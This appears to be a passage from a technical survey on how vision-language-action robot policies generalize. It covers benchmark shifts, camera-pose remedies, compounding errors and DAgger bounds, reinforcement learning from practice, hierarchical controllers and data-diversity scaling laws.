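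The low scores at Level 1 are mainly due to limited training data and a strict time limit rather than poor generalization. The policies had about four demonstrations per task, and a rollout counted as a failure if it took longer than 1.1 times the average human demonstration. Some failed rollouts would have succeeded with more time, although the gains leveled off beyond 1.3 times the average.

Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 trajectories from LIBERO-Plus. It succeeded in 0.9% of Level 1 rollouts, and they conclude that varied movements matter more than the amount of data. The comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because only the new demonstrations included tasks like those in the test.

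LIBERO-Gen, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026 in *Dismantling the Illusion of Vision-Language-Action Models Competence via Explicit Distributional Shifts*, sorts tests by their relation to the training distribution into in-distribution, compositional and domain generalization tests. Compositional tests recombine factors that training covered separately. π0.5 did best of the tested policies, scoring 64.0% on spatial recombinations and 21.2% on task recombinations, a large gap that an average of the two would hide.

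### Picking one of five objects

LIBERO-Plus and LIBERO-X mostly introduce their changes after training. Emukpere, Deffayet and Renders (2026) also varied the training data in *Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding*. They put an apple, an orange, a Rubik's cube, a mug and a large marker in front of a simulated Franka arm and instructed the policy to "grasp the [object]". The grasping movement is much the same every time, so the task separates choosing an object from picking it up.

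Demonstrations came from agents that had learned the task by reinforcement learning with access to the objects' exact positions. This let the researchers record up to 100,000 demonstrations for each setting. They placed the objects in four increasingly random ways:

- *Small jitter*: each object has its own region of 4 × 6 cm, about as much variation as in LIBERO.
- *Medium jitter*: the regions grow to 8 × 12 cm.
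- *Large jitter*: they grow to 12 × 16 cm.
- *Full random*: any object can lie anywhere in a 35 × 50 cm workspace.

At each step they trained new policies on data from that setting. They used SmolVLA, a 450-million-parameter VLA, throughout, and also π0.5 at the two hardest steps. For π0.5 they trained only the action expert. Each result is for the best of several configurations, over 100 rollouts.

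They recorded whether the hand ended within 5 cm of the named object (*reach*), whether the robot grasped any object at any point (*grasp-anything*), and whether it held the named object at the end (*success*). The table gives percentages. Where the researchers tried two dataset sizes, it shows results for the larger.

| Policy | Placement | Demonstrations | Reach | Grasp-anything | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
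| SmolVLA | small jitter | not listed | 100 | 98 | 90 |
| SmolVLA | medium jitter | 1,000 | 100 | 54 | 42 |
| SmolVLA | large jitter | 5,000 | 100 | 55 | 48 |
| SmolVLA | full random | 100,000 | 4 | 10 | 1 |
| π0.5 | large jitter | 5,000 | 67 | 22 | 18 |
| π0.5 | full random | 100,000 | 16 | 15 | 6 |

More data helped a little in the jitter settings. With large jitter, increasing the demonstrations from 1,000 to 5,000 raised SmolVLA's success from 41% to 48% and π0.5's from 10% to 18%. With full randomization, ten times as much data made no difference to SmolVLA and raised π0.5's success from 4% to 6%.

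A separate test used small jitter, but each object appeared in three of the five regions during training and in the other two at test time. The policy had trained on every object and every region, but not on the pairings used at test time. On the trained pairings, SmolVLA reached the named object in 100% of rollouts and succeeded in 44%. On the held-out pairings, it reached the named object in 2% and never succeeded, although it still grasped something in 31%.

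A policy that chose one of the five regions at random would reach the named object about 20% of the time. SmolVLA's 2% is far lower, so when told "apple", the policy seems to have moved the arm to the places where apples had been in training.

### Do skills fail, or does grounding?

Emukpere and colleagues conclude that policies keep the skill of grasping but lose *grounding*, the link from the instruction to the right object. Fang and colleagues conclude nearly the opposite from INT-ACT, where policies kept the right intentions but failed to carry them out. The two studies used different measures, shifts and training data.

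Much of the disagreement comes from using different measures. With large jitter, SmolVLA's hand ended near the right object every time, but 45 of its 52 failures involved no grasp. Fang and colleagues described this kind of execution failure. Emukpere and colleagues judge the skill by whether the robot grasps anything, and by that measure SmolVLA also fell, from 98% with small jitter to 55% with large jitter.

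They attribute the high reach rate to memorized regions, since each object always lies in its own region. Memorization can only be part of the explanation. With large jitter and evenly spread objects, a hand that always went to the middle of the region would end within 5 cm of the object only about 40% of the time. SmolVLA's rate was 100%, so it probably used the region to choose where to go and the camera images to find the object there. π0.5 behaved similarly when it followed the wrong object to a new position.

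Neither conclusion fits the fully randomized results well. SmolVLA reached the target in 4% of rollouts, about as often as a hand stopping at a random spot in the workspace would, and it grasped nothing in 90%. With only one object on the table, and so no target to choose, SmolVLA trained on 10,000 demonstrations reached the object in 38% of rollouts and succeeded in 15%, compared with a 2% success rate with two objects. Emukpere and colleagues take the rise as proof that target selection was the problem. Selection does explain the rise, but SmolVLA still failed in 85% of the one-object rollouts.

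The kind of shift explains the rest of the difference. Full randomization shows how hard the task is to learn, since the policies trained on the same random placements. Only the held-out pairings are out of distribution, and they break the link between an object and its usual place. INT-ACT mostly changed the objects, the wording and the clutter, so its policies could still rely on many of the same visual cues. When INT-ACT included a tempting wrong choice, the orange near the orange juice, intention rates fell sharply there too.

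The breadth of the training data probably matters too. BridgeV2 shows many objects in many household scenes, so an object's name predicts its location less reliably than in a dataset of five objects in five regions. However, neither study varied breadth on its own. Testing a BridgeV2-trained policy on object-location pairings held out of training would show whether it still reaches for the right object. Breadth alone is not enough, since SmolVLA failed even after training on 100,000 fully random demonstrations.

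### Repairing a moved camera

A moved camera should be the easiest geometric shift to repair, because the policy has already learned the right movement. Fei and colleagues replayed LIBERO demonstrations under altered conditions, collected more than 20,000 successful trajectories and fine-tuned OpenVLA-OFT on them. Success with a moved camera rose from 55.6% to 92.8%. After this training, the tests were no longer out of distribution with respect to camera angle, but the result shows that the policy could learn to convert the new views into actions without any new movements.

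Success from new starting poses rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%. The added data included no new starting poses. It also left out moved targets because automatically generated movements toward them were unreliable. Rendering a recorded scene again can change the camera position, but moving an object such as a cup requires a different demonstration.

A policy can sometimes handle camera angles it wasn't trained on. *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) trained a policy on paired views of a scene, with an extra loss term that links the two views. Success improved at angles around the scene and distances withheld from training, but not for every kind of camera change. The method also lowered success at the normal camera position when the paired views covered only part of the range.

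A more direct remedy is to tell the policy where the camera is. Jiang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Do You Know Where Your Camera Is?*, did this for ACT, SmolVLA and Diffusion Policy, an imitation-learning method that uses a diffusion head. For each pixel, they computed the line along which the camera sees it and gave the policy six numbers describing that line:

$$r_{uv} = (d_{uv},\; c \times d_{uv}), \qquad d_{uv} \propto R^\top K^{-1}(u, v, 1)^\top, \qquad c = -R^\top t$$

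Here $d_{uv}$ is the direction of the line and $c$ is the position of the camera, both in the robot's coordinates. These *Plücker coordinates* give the policy the part of the conversion that it could memorize if the camera were fixed.

Jiang and colleagues tested policies on six simulated tasks, each with a fixed and a randomized background. Policies that were not given the camera's position often inferred it from the static background, and this shortcut failed when the workspace or the camera moved. Giving them the position restored performance with ordinary color images and no depth sensor. So at least in these tasks, the policies that failed could still recognize and grasp the objects but could not convert image coordinates to robot coordinates.

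*ATK* (2025) adjusts for a moved camera without changing the policy. It tracks a few points on the objects, uses the known positions of the old and new cameras to compute where those points would appear in the original view, and passes the result to the policy. The policy kept working from three new angles, but the evidence is a video demonstration rather than a success rate.

Without such help, camera shifts remain difficult even for recent policies. *Do World Action Models Generalize Better than VLAs?* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduced RoboTwin 2.0-Plus, a simulated benchmark for two-armed robots. On this benchmark, *ΔWAM* reports that its own policy's success rate fell from 92.2% to 19.1% when the camera moved. π0.5 did best of the six tested policies, with 45.6%.

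Methods that make a policy robust to changes in appearance don't fix the other geometric failures. DILL, the method in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (2026), made a policy much less sensitive to visual changes, but the policy still did poorly with new starting poses and reworded instructions. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) attributes its policy's trouble with moved objects to an action expert that could not adapt its paths to placements not seen in training.

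The most convincing remedy so far for moved objects is to spread the same number of demonstrations over several layouts, which Chen and colleagues tried on a physical arm.

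## From the chosen action to the finished task: growing errors and separate controllers

The shifts described so far come from outside the policy, such as a moved cup or camera. A policy also causes shifts itself, because each action changes the next camera image. If the hand stops 5 mm too far to the left, the next image shows the cup from a position the hand never occupied in the demonstrations, and the policy has to choose its next action without a matching example.

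Good choices on single images therefore do not guarantee a finished task. Suppose a policy picks an acceptable action for 99% of the images from a new kitchen. If a task takes 50 decisions and mistakes are independent, only about 60% of rollouts contain no mistake. At 96% per image, only about 13% do. Whether the other rollouts succeed depends on whether the policy can recover from its mistakes.

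### Why small mistakes multiply

Behavior cloning treats training and test situations as if they came from the same distribution. As Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, pointed out, the policy's own actions determine which situations it meets. They derived a limit on how much this can cost. Let a task have $T$ steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1, and let $J(\pi)$ be the expected total cost of the policy and $J(\pi^*)$ that of the expert who gave the demonstrations. If the policy differs from the expert with probability $\epsilon$ in the situations that the expert encounters, then

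$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon$$

The bound grows with the square of $T$ because it multiplies the chance of a departure from the expert by the extra cost that follows, and each can grow with $T$. Over $T$ steps, the chance that the policy ever departs from the expert is at most $T\epsilon$. After a departure, the training data no longer constrains the policy, so it may incur the maximum cost at every step, which adds at most $T$. With $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $T = 50$, the chance of a departure is at most 0.5 and the expected extra cost is at most 25, half of the worst possible total. At $T = 100$, the bound is 100, which is uninformative because a 100-step rollout can't cost more than that.

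The bound is only an upper limit, but in some problems the error does grow with the square of $T$. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites one in which a model predicts each item of a sequence from the item before. With a 1% error rate and 50 items, the model makes 0.5 mistakes on average if it always receives the correct previous item. If it has to use its own previous output, the paper's formula gives an average of 9.4 mistakes.

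### Letting an expert correct the policy's own rollouts

The remedy in the same paper is *DAgger*, short for dataset aggregation:

1. An expert does the task, and the policy trains on the recordings.
2. The policy does the task itself, mistakes included.
3. The expert labels every situation that the policy reached with the action he or she would have taken there.
4. These labels join the dataset, the policy trains on all of it, and the process returns to step 2.

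The dataset now includes the situations that the policy's mistakes lead to. For a policy with error rate $\epsilon$ in its own situations, Ross and colleagues prove that

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\epsilon$$

Here $u$ is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. With $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $T = 50$, the extra cost is at most 0.5 when $u = 1$, and at most 2.5 when a mistake takes up to five steps to repair ($u = 5$). If a mistake can't be repaired, such as when the robot drops an egg, $u$ can be as large as 50 and the limit is 25 again.

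Comparing 25 with 0.5 makes DAgger look somewhat better than it is, because $\epsilon$ means different things in the two bounds. A policy that errs 1% of the time in the expert's situations probably errs more often in the situations that its own mistakes create. The guarantee for the full procedure also adds a constant that does not grow with $T$, and the number of training rounds it requires grows roughly in proportion to $uT$.

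Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game with a human expert and on Super Mario Bros. with a planning program as the expert. Labeling is harder with a robot arm, because a person would have to say how they would move it in thousands of situations without actually moving it. Robot researchers often use a variant in which a person watches and takes over when the policy is about to fail.

### When no action is exactly right

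Both bounds count each action as either right or wrong, which suits games with a few buttons. Motor commands are continuous, and a policy almost never outputs exactly the demonstrator's value, so $\epsilon$ would be close to 1 at every step and the bounds would be useless. The analysis must instead consider whether small errors grow or shrink. For example, a 1 mm error that grows by 10% per step reaches about 12 cm after 50 steps, while one that shrinks by 10% per step becomes negligible.

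Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, showed that errors can grow exponentially even when the expert's actions vary smoothly with the situation and disturbances to the physical system die out exponentially, both when nobody acts and when the expert is in control. For some such systems, any smooth, deterministic policy learned only from the demonstrations makes execution errors that exceed the best achievable error on the situations the expert encounters by a factor exponential in $T$.

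The proof considers two possible systems, each with its own expert. The demonstrations are too few to show which system the robot is in, and each expert's behavior would destabilize the other system. Doing nothing would keep both systems stable but would not imitate either expert. Any smooth policy the learner chooses destabilizes one of the two systems, and small errors then grow.

Simchowitz and colleagues' result does not cover policies that output chunks of actions or whose randomness depends strongly on the situation, as in a diffusion policy. It also does not apply when the demonstrations are spread widely enough around the expert's usual path, in which case plain behavior cloning works. But if the physical system is unstable, no method can avoid exponential error growth in the worst case without further interaction with the environment or the expert.

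In simulations of the hard case, ordinary behavior cloning accumulated large errors. Diffusion Policy did better, and executing chunks of four or eight actions improved it further. Sending random commands or no commands gave larger errors at first, but those errors did not grow, and both ended with smaller errors than all the learned policies.

These are worst-case results for systems designed to be difficult, so they don't predict how fast errors grow when a robot reaches for a cup. They do give a reason why action chunks and diffusion heads became popular, besides the need to represent several ways around an obstacle.

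### What a robust backbone can and cannot supply

In these bounds, a robust backbone lowers $\epsilon$ on unfamiliar images, which can make a large difference, such as 60% error-free rollouts instead of 13%. It also delays the first mistake, so the robot may finish a short task before making one.

Demonstrators usually succeed, so few recordings show how to recover from a mistake such as closing the gripper on air beside a cup. A VLM may recognize from its web data that the hand is empty, but that data contains no motor commands for opening the hand, backing off and trying again. If the robot data contains none either, the policy has to extrapolate, however well its backbone describes the scene. Demonstrations that start from awkward positions or include corrected mistakes can supply the missing examples, which is one practical interpretation of the finding about widely spread data.

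### How rollouts go wrong in practice

A physical comparison gives some idea of which mistakes end rollouts. For *Experiences from Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation*, researchers replayed the logs and videos of failed rollouts and assigned each failure to its earliest identifiable error. Among 180 failures, pooled over four policies and over real and simulated tests, the largest groups were:

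- misaligned grasps (32%), in which the gripper closed on air, slipped or pushed the object away
- badly timed or misplaced releases (18%), such as letting go of a sponge over the rim of a pot
- drift (15%), in which small deviations built up over a long task, often while something blocked the camera's view
- the wrong task or object (10%), as when the instruction to put a sponge in a pot set off the dish-cleaning routine

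Most of the remaining failures had labels such as faulty perception or poor timing, which overlap with these groups. The researchers say many failures are hard to trace to a single cause, so the percentages are rough.

The failures look like a larger version of the gap between intention and execution that Fang and colleagues measured. With objects in unfamiliar positions, OpenVLA-OFT and RDT-1B, a diffusion policy with a billion parameters, brought the gripper to roughly the right place about 80% of the time. Neither succeeded in more than 15% of rollouts on any task, and in the sponge task the gripper often missed by less than a centimeter. Even with objects in familiar positions, both succeeded only 23–29% of the time on the two easiest tasks, so they lacked precision before any shift.

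It is unclear how many of these failures come from accumulated error. Only the drift category describes accumulation directly, but a gripper that misses a sponge by 8 mm may have made one bad prediction or many slightly bad ones. Distinguishing the two cases would require restarting the policy just before the grasp and checking whether it still misses.

Later steps can also affect earlier ones. In simulation, π0 picked up a cube of a named color in 60% to 80% of rollouts but never stacked one cube on another. It often grasped the cube and then misplaced it or released it badly. When told to put the blue cube on the red one, π0 picked up the blue cube only about 35% of the time, compared with about 75% when picking it up was the whole task. The cube was no harder to grasp, so the longer instruction seems to have disrupted the first movement.

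### Acting in chunks

A policy that predicts actions in chunks of several at once makes fewer decisions at which it can react to its own mistakes. At 50 commands per second, a five-minute task takes 15,000 commands, but only 300 decisions if each chunk holds 50. The commands in a chunk do not depend on images taken while it runs, so during that time the policy can't amplify an error by responding badly to it. If the physical system is stable, the error may shrink before the next decision.

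Chunking makes the policy slower to react. If a cup slips early in a chunk, the policy can't respond until its next prediction. Chunking also doesn't teach the policy to recover from errors, because the policy still learns each chunk from the demonstrations. Kadam and Parsa report that chunking is now standard in manipulation, while most navigation VLAs still predict one step at a time. World-action models have a related problem with their predicted frames, which DreamZero limits by replacing those frames with real ones.

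### Learning from the robot's own attempts

Reinforcement learning goes beyond DAgger because the policy can also learn from its own successes and failures, without an expert's answer for each situation. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π\*0.6*, a report from Physical Intelligence, developed a method called RECAP and applied it to a successor of π0.5. They train the starting policy on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations, fine-tune it for one task, and then repeat three steps:

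1. The robot attempts the task. A person marks each attempt as a success or a failure, and may take over during some attempts to correct a mistake.
2. A separate network, the *value function* $V$, learns to predict how far a situation is from success. It outputs roughly the negative of the number of remaining steps, and a very low value if failure is likely.
3. The policy trains on all the data collected so far, with a text label that marks each action as better or worse than a threshold. At run time, the robot always receives the label for good actions.

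The label depends on the *advantage* of an action, which compares the progress it brought with the time it took:

$$A(o_t, a_t) = \sum_{t'=t}^{t+N-1} r_{t'} + V(o_{t+N}) - V(o_t)$$

The reward $r$ is −1 for every step until the task ends. Ignoring the method's scaling, suppose the value function predicts 100 remaining steps, and ten steps later it predicts 80. The advantage is −10 − 80 + 100 = 10, so the robot is ten steps ahead of the prediction. If the gripper instead misses the cup and the prediction stays at 100, the advantage is −10, so the policy can learn from the failed attempt without learning to repeat it. The method always labels human corrections as good actions.

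Amin and colleagues tested RECAP on a stationary two-armed robot. The table shows the tasks for which they describe the amount of practice.

| Task | Attempts per round | Result after two rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Folding T-shirts and shorts | 300, no human corrections | over 90% success, 50% more finished per hour |
| Assembling and labeling boxes | 600, and 360 more with corrections | about 90% success at folding and at labeling the box, twice as many finished per hour |
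| Folding one T-shirt with the collar up, from a position where the earlier policy often failed | 600, no human corrections | 97% success |

On the hardest tasks, folding a wide range of laundry and making espresso, practice more than doubled the number of tasks finished per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. The comparison policy had the same pretraining and was also fine-tuned on demonstrations of the task, so the gain comes from the data the robot collected. Two established reinforcement-learning methods trained on the same data did much worse on the T-shirt task. The box-assembly rate fell after one round of practice and rose only after the next.

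They describe a practical limit on human corrections that the theory of DAgger leaves out. Taking over from a moving robot is disruptive, and even skilled operators do it inconsistently and do not improve subtle qualities such as speed. In their experience, corrections mainly fix large mistakes, while the robot's own attempts refine the rest.

RECAP supplies the recovery data that a pretrained backbone lacks, but it does so by making unfamiliar situations familiar. Amin and colleagues measured success mainly on tasks the robot had practiced. They also report that the policy folded new items in a new home for over two hours without interruption, but they give no success rate for that test. The results do not show whether practice in one kitchen helps in another. People still have to judge the outcomes, reset the scene and supply corrections. The method explores little beyond what the policy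 already tends to do, so it works best when the starting policy is reasonable.

### Separating the choice from the movement

Another response to growing errors is to give the pretrained model fewer decisions. In a *hierarchical* design, a VLM outputs an intermediate plan $z$ and a separately trained controller carries it out. Kadam and Parsa describe such a policy as a product of two parts. In simplified form, with the VLM first, it is

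$$\pi(A \mid o) = \pi_{\text{VLM}}(z \mid I, \ell) \cdot \pi_{\text{controller}}(A \mid z, I, q)$$

The task succeeds only if the plan is good and the controller can execute it. If, for example, the plan is right 95% of the time and the controller completes 60% of good plans, the robot succeeds 57% of the time. A perfect VLM would raise this only to 60%, so a hierarchy moves much of the remaining problem into the controller. The hierarchy may still help because the controller can be small and fast, and can use sensors that the VLM doesn't have.

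*HAMSTER* (Li, Deng and colleagues, 2025) uses a path drawn on the camera image as the plan. A 13-billion-parameter VLM takes the first image and the instruction and outputs a list of points $(x, y)$ for the gripper to follow, marking where it should open or close. A second policy then follows the path using depth information and the state of the robot's body. The VLM runs only once per task, so its own errors can't accumulate, but it can't revise the path if the object falls over.

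Image paths are much easier to obtain than motor commands, because software can extract them from simulations or from recordings of other robots. Li and colleagues fine-tuned the VLM on 770,000 pointing tasks, 320,000 simulated paths and 110,000 paths from BridgeV2 and DROID. None of this data came from the test environment. On a physical robot, HAMSTER's success rate averaged 20 percentage points higher than OpenVLA's over seven kinds of shift. This was a relative gain of 50%, which implies average success rates of about 60% for HAMSTER and 40% for OpenVLA.

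The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the hierarchy, since HAMSTER also has a larger VLM, depth information and different training data. But it does suggest a use for pointing skills, which seemed not to help before. HAMSTER's pointing tasks come from RoboPoint, which had not improved CALVIN scores when Zhang and colleagues trained a VLM on it and then converted the VLM into a policy. HAMSTER's VLM outputs locations in the image, so the controller receives them directly.

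In navigation, the plan can be a phrase. *NaVILA* (Cheng, Kautz and colleagues, 2024) fine-tuned a VLM to respond to an instruction and a series of camera images with commands such as "turn right 30 degrees". Simple code converts each command into a speed and a duration, so this one becomes a one-second turn. A walking policy, trained by reinforcement learning in simulation, then controls the 12 leg joints of a four-legged robot, using a laser scanner to detect the ground and obstacles. The VLM's training data included 20,000 routes extracted from YouTube walking tours, which contain no robot commands.

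NaVILA followed 88% of 25 instructions on a physical robot, and 75% of the complex ones. In a simulated benchmark that includes the robot's joint movements, the walking policy with the laser scanner had a success rate 14% higher than one without terrain sensing. So even when a command is correct, whether the robot reaches its destination can depend on the controller. Cheng and colleagues also ran the same VLM on two humanoid robots with different walking policies, which a VLM trained to output one robot's joint commands could not do.

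Walking suits this division better than grasping. The VLM receives a new image after each command, so it can correct a turn that went slightly too far, and an error of a few centimeters in a hallway is harmless. The walking policy also learned by trial and error, so its training included stumbling and recovering. Many grasping policies are trained only on successful demonstrations, so they get no practice recovering from mistakes.

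In *HomeBody* (Stanford and Caltech, September 2026), Huh, Gu and colleagues ask whether a robot still needs a learned VLA between a capable VLM and its basic skills. In their system, GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's current flagship model, directs a Unitree G1 humanoid by calling skills from a library, which covers navigating, picking up, placing, opening a drawer and picking something out of it. Each skill takes a target and returns its result to the model, which can then change its next decision. Retries and visual feedback within a skill also correct some errors before the model has to intervene.

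The robot worked in a kitchen for which its skills had no training data. Before receiving a task, it explored the room with cameras and a laser scanner, and Astra used the recordings to build a simulated copy, so the system already had information about the kitchen when the task began. In one demonstration, the robot gathered coffee bags and threw away cartons. In another, it used images saved during exploration to fetch medicine from a drawer that was out of view.

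On the project page, Huh and colleagues show videos of these tasks but report no success rates or numbers of trials. HomeBody is evidence that the design can work, but the page doesn't show how often it does. Careful movement also seems slow, because the clip of the robot picking an object out of a drawer plays at up to 14 times normal speed. Astra can combine the existing skills in new ways, but folding a shirt would require another skill, which someone would first have to make work on unfamiliar shirts.

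## Which robot data widens generalization

Chen and colleagues' robot arm handled moved objects much better once its demonstrations covered several layouts. Some researchers conclude more broadly that a policy generalizes about as far as its robot data varies, and that the backbone's web data matters less. To test this, they train the same model on different datasets, instead of swapping the backbone as other experiments do.

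### Fewer tasks or fewer recordings

*RT-1* (2022) reports an early experiment of this kind. Google's researchers trained the same policy on four reduced versions of its dataset of 130,000 demonstrations. Three versions kept every task (distinct instruction) but capped the demonstrations of each at 200, 100 or 50. The fourth dropped the quarter of the tasks with the fewest demonstrations, which removed only 3% of the data. The table gives success rates in percent on physical robots.

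| Training data | Familiar tasks | New instructions | Distractors | New backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks, all data | 97 | 76 | 83 | 59 |
| All tasks, 51% of the data | 71 | 52 | 39 | 59 |
| All tasks, 37% of the data | 55 | 57 | 35 | 47 |
| All tasks, 22% of the data | 59 | 14 | 31 | 41 |
| 75% of tasks, 97% of the data | 86 | 67 | 42 | 53 |

Removing a quarter of the tasks, and with them 3% of the demonstrations, hurt performance about as much as removing half of the demonstrations, averaged over the three kinds of unfamiliar test. The researchers conclude that diversity matters more than quantity. The policy trained on fewer tasks did better on new instructions than the one trained on half of the demonstrations, and slightly worse on new backgrounds. Each kind of test covered only 21 to 30 tasks, so gaps of a few points mean little.

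The same model also benefited from data that looked quite different. Adding simulated demonstrations with objects missing from the real recordings raised success with the physical objects from 23% to 87%. On tasks that required a skill no demonstration had shown with those objects, success rose from 7% to 33%. Adding 209,000 grasps from another type of robot raised success at picking objects from a bin from 22% to 39%. Training on the other robot's data alone gave 0%, so the model still needed its own robot's recordings to learn how to move.

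### A power law for rooms and objects

The tasks removed from RT-1's training data differed in both objects and skills. *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024), from Tsinghua University and two Shanghai institutes, varied objects and rooms separately. The researchers collected more than 40,000 demonstrations with a hand-held gripper, which a person can carry between rooms without a robot. They trained a separate policy for each task, with no instructions, so "new objects" here means other objects of the same kind.

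They studied two tasks in detail. In the first, the robot picks up a bottle, tilts it over a mug and puts it on a red coaster. The cap stays on throughout. In the second, it picks up a computer mouse and sets it on a mouse pad facing forward, sometimes after pushing it straight. A tester gave each step 0 to 3 points, and the score is the total divided by the maximum possible. For example, a bottle whose mouth ended above the mug's rim, so that only some water would go in, earned 2 points for pouring. To reduce bias, the testers ran the policies in shuffled order from identical starting positions, without knowing which policy was which.

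The researchers recorded demonstrations with 32 objects in one room, with one object in 32 rooms, and with 32 room-object pairs, each with a different room and a different object. They recorded about 120 demonstrations for each object, room or pair. They trained policies on 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or all 32 objects, rooms or pairs, then ran each policy 40 times with new objects, new rooms or both. The table gives the scores for the mouse task. The last column comes from the power law discussed below.

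| Number in training | New objects | New rooms | Both new | Both new, fitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.13 | −0.26 |
| 2 | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.15 | 0.21 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| 8 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| 16 | 0.89 | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| 32 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.88 |

New objects seem easier to handle than new rooms, although the measured columns come from separate test sessions and are only roughly comparable.

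The researchers describe each trend with a power law:

$$Y = \beta X^{\alpha}$$

$X$ is the number of training objects, rooms or object-room pairs, and $Y$ is 1 minus the score. For the mouse task with both the object and room new, the measured scores give $\beta \approx 1.26$ and $\alpha \approx -0.68$. With 32 pairs, $Y \approx 1.26 \times 32^{-0.68} \approx 0.12$, so the predicted score is 0.88, compared with 0.92 measured. Each doubling of the pairs reduces $Y$ by about 38%. The researchers extrapolate that a score of 0.99 would take 1,191 pairs, but leave testing this prediction to future work.

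The prediction is fragile because it extrapolates 37-fold from six points that don't lie on a straight line. The fitted score is too high for 2 to 8 pairs, too low for 32, and negative for a single pair. Starting from the measured score at 32 pairs and keeping the fitted slope gives about 660 pairs instead of 1,191, and continuing the steeper trend between 16 and 32 pairs gives about 140. The researchers also acknowledge that some error may remain however much data they add, but six points are too few to estimate it. If that error is above 0.01, no number of pairs will bring the score to 0.99.

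Their finding that more demonstrations of the same pairs eventually stop helping is more secure. With about 220 demonstrations in total, the mouse policy scored 0.15 when they came from two pairs and 0.70 when they came from 32. With all 32 pairs, the policy scored 0.93 when trained on half of the demonstrations and 0.92 when trained on the full set. Scores stopped improving at about 400 demonstrations for 8 pairs, 800 for 16 and 1,600 for 32, or about 50 per pair. Recording several objects in each room helped when there were few rooms, but the advantage had almost disappeared by 16 rooms.

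They therefore recommend visiting as many rooms as possible and recording 50 demonstrations in each, using a different object in every room. They tested this on two more tasks, folding a towel and unplugging a charger, with 32 room-object pairs per task. Four people collected the data in one afternoon. In eight new rooms with new objects, the towel policy succeeded in 87.5% of rollouts and the charger policy in 90%. These are high rates for zero-shot tests on a physical robot, though each policy can do only one short task.

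### Can varied data replace pretraining?

All the policies above started from the pretrained image encoder DINOv2. The researchers also compared four versions of the bottle policy that differed in how they used this encoder, training each on half of the demonstrations from the 32 pairs. The version with a fully fine-tuned encoder scored 0.90. The version with LoRA, a method that trains only a small number of added weights, scored 0.72. The same network scored 0.03 when it started from random weights and 0.00 when it kept the pretrained weights frozen. At least for this encoder, 32 varied pairs did not make up for missing pretraining, and pretraining helped only when the encoder was also trained on the robot data.

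The test is somewhat unfair to training from scratch, because a large vision transformer needs far more than about 1,800 demonstrations to learn useful visual features, and the researchers did not try a small network designed for little data. Brohan and colleagues' experiments with RT-2 had the same weakness. Larger pretrained encoders did score higher, with 0.66, 0.81 and 0.90 for the small, medium and large versions, but a larger action head did not help. The researchers fitted the power law with only one encoder, so it is unknown whether a better one would change the slope.

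### Why more data can make a policy worse

Each policy in those experiments had only one task, so rooms and objects varied independently of the task. Large robot datasets, however, combine recordings from many laboratories, each with its own tasks, cameras and tables. Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, argue that this structure teaches policies shortcuts. In SimplerEnv, they told three policies trained on Open X-Embodiment to put a spoon on a towel, a task from BridgeV2. All three repeatedly picked up a Coke can instead, a task found only in RT-1's part of the data.

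They examined 27 of the datasets in that pool. Images within each dataset varied far less than those in common vision datasets, and images from different datasets formed separate clusters. The pool contains 182,158 distinct instructions, only 165 of which appear in more than one dataset.

Their theoretical argument divides what varies in the recordings into two parts. Let $u$ stand for whatever determines the right action, such as the instruction and the object's position, and $v$ for irrelevant factors such as the camera angle. A shortcut can form when $v$ predicts $u$ in the training data. They measure this with normalized mutual information:

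$$\bar I(u,v) = \frac{2\,I(u,v)}{H(u) + H(v)}$$

As before, $I$ is shared information and $H$ is entropy, or uncertainty, both measured here in bits. The measure is 0 when $u$ and $v$ are independent and 1 when each determines the other.

Suppose that the data consists of two equally large sub-datasets with no values in common, and that $u$ and $v$ are independent within each. The camera angle then reveals which sub-dataset a recording comes from, and so provides exactly one bit about the task. This gives

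$$\bar I(u,v) = \frac{4}{C_{\text{div}} + 4}, \qquad C_{\text{div}} = H(u_1) + H(u_2) + H(v_1) + H(v_2)$$

If each sub-dataset has one task and one camera angle, $C_{\text{div}}$ is 0 and the measure is 1. If each has eight equally common tasks and eight equally common angles, every entropy is 3 bits, $C_{\text{div}}$ is 12 and the measure falls to 0.25. The shared information is still one bit, so the camera angle still identifies the sub-dataset. But each sub-dataset now contains eight tasks, so the policy has to use the instruction to choose among them.

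The other part of the argument concerns overlap. Let $C_{\text{int}}$ measure how often each sub-dataset uses values that also occur in the other, from 0 for no overlap to 4 for complete overlap. Xing and colleagues derive the limit

$$\bar I(u,v) \le \frac{4 - C_{\text{int}}}{C_{\text{div}} + 4 - C_{\text{int}}}$$

The proof assumes that shared values are uninformative, which is true only if they are equally common in both sub-datasets. Suppose one laboratory films from the left in 90% of its recordings and uses a cup in 90%, while another does each in 10%. Every value occurs in both sub-datasets, so the limit is 0, but the true value is 0.32. Laboratories that want to break a shortcut therefore have to record the shared conditions in similar proportions, not just include a few examples of each.

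They also explain why policies would rely on camera images more than on instructions. In a simple linear model, the factor that differs more between sub-datasets has a larger effect on the first training steps. Images from different laboratories differ greatly, while their instructions tend to be similar, so the policy learns the visual cue first.

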